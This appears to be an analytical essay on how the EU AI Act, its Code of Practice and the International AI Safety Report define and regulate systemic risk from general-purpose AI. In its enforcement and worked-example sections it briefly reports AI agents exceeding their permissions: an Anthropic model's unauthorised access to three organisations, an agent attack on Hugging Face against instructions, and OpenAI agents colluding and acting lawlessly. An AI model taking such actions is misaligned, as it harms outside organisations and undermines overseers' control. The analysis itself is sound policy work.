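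Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they draw up a list from the types of risk in an appendix to the Code, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Bias or harm to privacy could therefore still count, but only if a provider identifies it as a systemic risk of its own model.

Providers identify these risks by considering a model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances", according to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through access to tools. These factors are very close to the 2026 Report's three conditions for loss of control, but the Code applies them to every kind of systemic risk.

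Providers then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess it again, until every identified risk is acceptable. They do this before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. Much depends on the provider's judgement, because a risk it fails to identify is left out of the later steps unless it is one of the four.

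By August 2025, the European Commission's (2025) list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. In 2026 the Commission said that "most of the relevant providers" had signed.

Companies that don't sign the code of practice have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a provider complies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

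### The omnibus and the compute threshold

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. The law postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. It does not change the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's edition of the Act shows no omnibus changes to Articles 51 and 52.

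According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, exclusive supervision of AI systems that run on a model from the same provider. One regulator can therefore examine both a company's model and the chatbot the company builds on it.

The threshold of 10^25 operations was still in force in late November 2026, but it has been in dispute for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

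A higher threshold would fit the Act's wording, since the class is meant for models near the frontier and 10^25 operations of training compute no longer shows that a model is near it. But better training methods let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, which is a reason not to raise the threshold too far. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is also no less dangerous after newer models have overtaken it.

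The Commission can change the threshold without a new law from Parliament and the member states. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note lists a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, but lists work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside.

### Enforcement since August 2026

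The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

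The unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff days before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reported that more than 30 providers received requests, but the Commission did not publish the full list. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

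In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the August round. The enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information, not fines or recalls.

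Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The analysis in Huxiu treats this exclusion as a loophole for unreleased models that AI companies test internally.

There are also good arguments that the Act applies before a model is released. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, Recital 114 calls for testing before release, and providers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will meet the capability condition. These provisions would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. But they are easiest to apply to a model that a company intends to release. It is much harder to argue that the exclusion does not apply to the research model behind most of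 the Hugging Face activity if OpenAI never meant to put that model on the EU market.

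## The same harms under both schemes

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, January 2025) opens its section on systemic risks with a note that its use of the term is "not identical" with the Act's. According to the note, the Act applies the term to general-purpose models that strongly affect society, judged by measures such as training compute and number of users. That is a fair description of the Act's class of models, but it omits the Act's definition of the risk itself, where the two documents conflict most.

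The Report's 2025 definition places systemic risks beyond the capabilities of individual models, while the Act requires them to be specific to such capabilities. On a strict reading, no risk could meet both definitions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows the difference. The Act classes software that evaluates job candidates as "high-risk" because of its use, but the general-purpose model underneath may pose systemic risks during training, before anyone has deployed it. In the Report, deployment makes a risk systemic. The 2026 edition dropped the clause about individual models, which removes the strict contradiction but keeps the emphasis on deployment.

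### How to read "specific"

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three ways to read the word "specific" in the Act. On one reading, a type of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost no risk qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On another, the risk only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, so almost every risk qualifies.

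Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a more open definition, but they conclude that the law best supports a reading between these extremes. On this reading, a risk is specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones. This matches the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with capabilities. Oddly, it also means that a very high risk is not systemic if it is equally high in old and new models.

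The condition about the EU market is also ambiguous, since it could refer only to economic effects. Hacker and colleagues prefer to count fundamental rights as part of the market's legal order. The definition, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, partly supports this reading because it lists harm to rights and to society among the reasons a risk may affect the market.

Even if a harm meets the definition, providers that sign the Code of Practice don't always have to assess it in full. Beyond the four specified risks, they decide which risks are systemic. They must consider the examples in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which include concentration of power and risks to critical sectors, economic security, the environment and non-human welfare, but they may conclude that their model poses no systemic risk of these kinds.

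### Four harms, and a variant

The table applies the middle reading of "specific" and the broad reading of the market condition.

| Harm | Category in the Report | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant impact on the EU market? | Can spread at scale across the value chain? | Does the Code require an assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Malicious use | Yes, if the newest models help much more than older ones | Yes, through public health and security | Yes, if products built on the model keep the ability | Always |
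| An AI agent attacks outside computers against instructions | Malfunction | Yes, if the attack takes skills that older models lack | Yes, if serious attacks are foreseeable | Yes, if other products inherit the behaviour | Always |
| Many banks rely on one frontier model, which fails | Systemic risk | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider identifies it as systemic |
| Many banks rely on one older, smaller model, which fails | Systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless the Commission designates the model, and doubtful even then |
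| Large-scale job loss | Systemic risk | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider identifies it as systemic |

The biological weapon is the easiest case under the Act, although the Report and the Code categorize biological risks differently. The Code's entry covers accidents as well as attacks. If a well-meaning researcher released a pathogen after following a chatbot's bad advice, this would still be a biological risk under the Code, but the bad advice would probably count as a malfunction under the Report.

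The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI is less clear about which biological models it covers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein-design model, meets or exceeds many of the criteria for systemic risk. But the Act first requires a model to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the paper finds the text ambiguous on whether biological models do. The Report counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose even though all its tasks lie in one field. A specialised biological model could therefore fall within the Report's scope but outside the Act's strictest rules, even if it were very dangerous.

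The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example of an agent attacking outside computers. It was a malfunction in the Report's terms, but it didn't meet the Report's definitions of loss of control because people could stop it without too much difficulty. The Code's definition is looser. In the European Commission's text, loss of control means humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if the loss is brief or easy to reverse. An incident like this could therefore count as loss of control under the Code.

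The Code also lists model tendencies that may lead to systemic risk, including "colluding" with other AI models and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. Both terms fit what OpenAI's agents did a year after the Code came out. The Act doesn't mention agents as a separate category, but the European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them.

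Suppose several hundred banks use the same model to decide when to sell bonds. The model misreads a news report, and they all sell at once. Prices collapse, and other institutions that hold the same bonds lose money. The Report's 2025 edition covers this under single points of failure, one of its systemic risks, although the misreading itself is a malfunction.

If the model is at the frontier, the dispute under the Act is about whether the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. A much weaker model could also misread a news report, but banks may give a more capable model more important decisions and check it less, so its errors would do more harm. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination. Evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, but people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more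 damage. A provider that accepted this argument would have to assess the risk to banks. There is some support for the argument in the Code, which lists critical sectors and economic security among its examples and treats chain reactions as a sign that a risk is systemic.

Now suppose the banks chose an older model because it was cheap. Its training took 5 × 10^24 operations, half the Act's threshold, and dozens of newer models outperform it. The bond market would crash just as badly, but the risk would no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, so it would not meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

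The Commission might still designate the model because of its impact, as Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows. Recital 111 treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, has proposed a method for measuring reach. But several hundred banks, however much depends on them, are far fewer than the 10,000 business users at which the Act presumes a high market impact.

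Designation might not help much anyway. Hacker and colleagues read the Act as making high-impact capabilities necessary for systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with designating a model for its reach alone. Once a model was designated, its provider would have to assess "systemic risks", but the definition of that term still contains the word "specific", so the provider could argue that a misread news report isn't one.

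Job loss meets several parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk. More capable models can do more kinds of work, and Bengio warns that disruption could be particularly severe if agents learn to complete longer sequences of tasks unsupervised. Such disruption would have a large effect on the EU market and spread through the businesses that build products on the models.

The harm is difficult to trace to a particular model. Bengio names three things that will largely determine the effect on jobs and wages: how fast capabilities improve, how widely businesses adopt AI, and how demand for labour changes as productivity rises. A developer can test only the first in its own model. Adoption can matter a great deal, since one study Bengio cites estimated that only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could automate were worth automating at the costs of the time. Several companies' models might also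 do the same job equally well, so removing any one of them would save few jobs. Every provider could therefore reasonably conclude that the risk doesn't stem from its own model, even if millions of people lost their jobs.

### The financial meaning and the list for online platforms

The term "systemic risk" is much older than either document. Economists developed it to explain how trouble at one institution can cause others to fail. When a bank fails, it can't repay the banks that lent to it, and frightened depositors may withdraw their money from healthy banks as well. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea through the bank runs of the 1930s to research in the 1980s and 1990s, and quote Kaufman and Scott's well-known definition, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU defined systemic risk in law as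 a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

The EU also uses the term in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. This applies the term to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It doesn't define systemic risk but lists four groups of harms that these companies must assess:

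- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

These harms are systemic mainly because a platform can spread them quickly to a great many people. None of them requires one failure to set off another.

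Many suspect that the Report's systemic category is a remainder for whatever is neither misuse nor malfunction, and by the older, financial meaning of "systemic" it largely is. Single points of failure fit that meaning well, especially in finance, where a shared fault could hit many banks at once and then spread to others through their losses. Job loss and carbon emissions can affect a whole society, but they build up through mass use, without one breakdown causing the next. Privacy breaches fit poorly, since a chatbot that leaks someone's medical history harms that person even if the rest of the system works perfectly, and copyright infringement fits even worse.

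The Digital Services Act uses "systemic" more broadly, so the term covers privacy violations, because privacy is a fundamental right, and a platform's spread of pirated books, because they are illegal content. But if "systemic" can cover any harm that reaches many people, it no longer distinguishes the Report's third category from misuse and malfunction, since fraud and faulty software can also reach many people.

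The Report defines systemic risks as those that come from widespread deployment. Risks to labour markets, market concentration and environmental harm clearly fit this definition, so the category is more coherent than a set of leftover risks would be. Privacy leaks and copyright infringement fit less well, because one developer with few customers could cause either. The Report dropped both in 2026, which made it more consistent with its definition. It also dropped the separate section on single points of failure, the risk that best fits the original sense of "systemic".

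### Objections to the two schemes

Hacker and colleagues call the Act's definition overspecified. They object to the market condition and to the limited attention to fundamental rights in the Code's specified risks, but their main objection is to the link with the most advanced models. Image generators far less advanced than those models have produced fake nude pictures of real people. A model can also lose its systemic status when better ones appear, even if just as many people use it in the same way.

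Language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk isn't specific to them, although their remaining errors may be more convincing and reach more people. The EU AI Act may therefore stop covering hallucinations because models have improved, even while the number of people misled is rising.

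In a statement published with the European Commission's text, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter write that they drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers, and that they want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. This narrow scope makes sense because the duties are demanding, and include state-of-the-art testing, outside evaluators and a formal decision on whether each risk is acceptable. It would be hard to justify all this for a small company whose model does nothing that free models can't already do. Regulators also know least about new capabilities, and the developer has the best chance of finding their dangers first.

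This defence relies on other rules to deal with older and more ordinary models. They do to some extent, because the Act regulates high-risk systems by their use, whatever model they run on. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the 2026 amendments postponed the duties on these systems, and Hacker and colleagues point out that many chatbots don't fall under any high-risk use.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models, for instance to spare small firms or to give companies a clear rule. They want the Act to present this limit as a choice about whom to regulate, without implying that lesser models can't pose systemic risks. That would be a better definition, but the duties still wouldn't apply to the banks' older model unless lawmakers also extended them to such models.

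*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the Report from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with hazards across people, organisations and technology together. On this view, no one can establish that a model is safe by studying it alone, because safety depends on the setting as well as the model's reliability. Accurate facial recognition can be dangerous, for example, if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots can use them safely because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

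Dobbe also objects to the Report's description of malfunctions as causing "unintended harm" to users who meant no harm. Once developers know how a system tends to fail, they can foresee the damage, and whether they prevented it matters more than whether the user intended it. Focusing on the user's intent may shift blame for a system's failures onto people with little power over it. The lawyers who filed invented citations should have checked them, but the company that sold them the chatbot could have expected that some lawyers wouldn't.

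The bank example supports Dobbe's case. The Report can classify the model's error as a malfunction and the banks' dependence on the model as a systemic risk, but neither would have caused the crash alone. A safety engineer would examine both together and ask why hundreds of banks had no limit on automatic sales.

Still, the Report's categories are for organising evidence, not for deciding who is responsible. Dobbe acknowledges that the 2025 edition discusses system safety, though not in its executive summary. Under the Code, providers should also consider the systems and software around a model as far as they can foresee them. Testing a model on its own can't prove that every product built on it will be safe, but it can reveal some dangers. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, is a problem in almost any setting. Dobbe therefore goes too far in concluding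 that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, if this means that we learn little from testing the model.

### A taxonomy from the Act's wording

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, started from the Act's definition and searched the academic literature for systemic risks. They based their search terms partly on the Act's language and examples, and found 1,781 documents in three databases. After removing duplicates, three researchers independently screened the remaining 1,452. They checked 112 closely and kept 86. From these they identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, such as competitive races and dependence on a few providers.

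The Report's 2025 edition would put only three of the 13 categories (economy, environment and power) mainly under systemic risks. Control and discrimination would be malfunctions, while democracy, information, security and warfare would largely be malicious use. Fundamental rights would be split between several headings. Governance failures are closer to the Report's difficulties of risk management, and harms to non-humans and irreversible social change have no heading.

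This count depends on some judgement, since "security", for example, includes arms races as well as cyberattacks. It also does not measure how likely the risks are, because Uuk and colleagues deliberately recorded what the literature discusses without judging whether it is plausible. They based this first version on a rapid review that included work that had not been peer reviewed.

They adopted the Act's definition but worked with a looser idea of large-scale threats to societies or economies, and did not test whether each risk was specific to the most advanced models. Many of their categories might fail that test. They also found that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident. That is closer to the Report's idea of systemic risk than to the biological attacks and cyberattacks on the Code's list.

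### Which harms developers have to assess

The Act's definition of systemic risk matters most to providers of the most advanced models, because it determines which risks they must by law assess and reduce. For providers that follow the Code, these always include biological weapons and agents that escape control, which the Report doesn't call systemic. Job loss, which the Report does call systemic, is mostly a matter for employment policy, such as retraining and unemployment benefits. Competition authorities deal with market concentration, and environmental and energy policy covers the power that data centres use. A provider must assess any of these that it identifies as a systemic risk of its own model, but it has a good deal of freedom not to identify them as such.

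Dividing the work this way makes sense because an AI company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but it can't set unemployment benefits or decide how many banks may depend on one supplier. Financial supervisors have more say over how banks use suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to manage the risks of relying on outside technology companies, whether or not a supplier's model is near the frontier.

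The drawback is that the people responsible for dealing with a harm may know little about the models behind it. Bengio found no established method for modelling the effects of a single point of failure in AI, or for predicting how a fault would spread. Providers that sign the Code send their risk reports to the AI Office, so a bank supervisor who wants to know how many banks rely on the same model will probably have to ask the banks.
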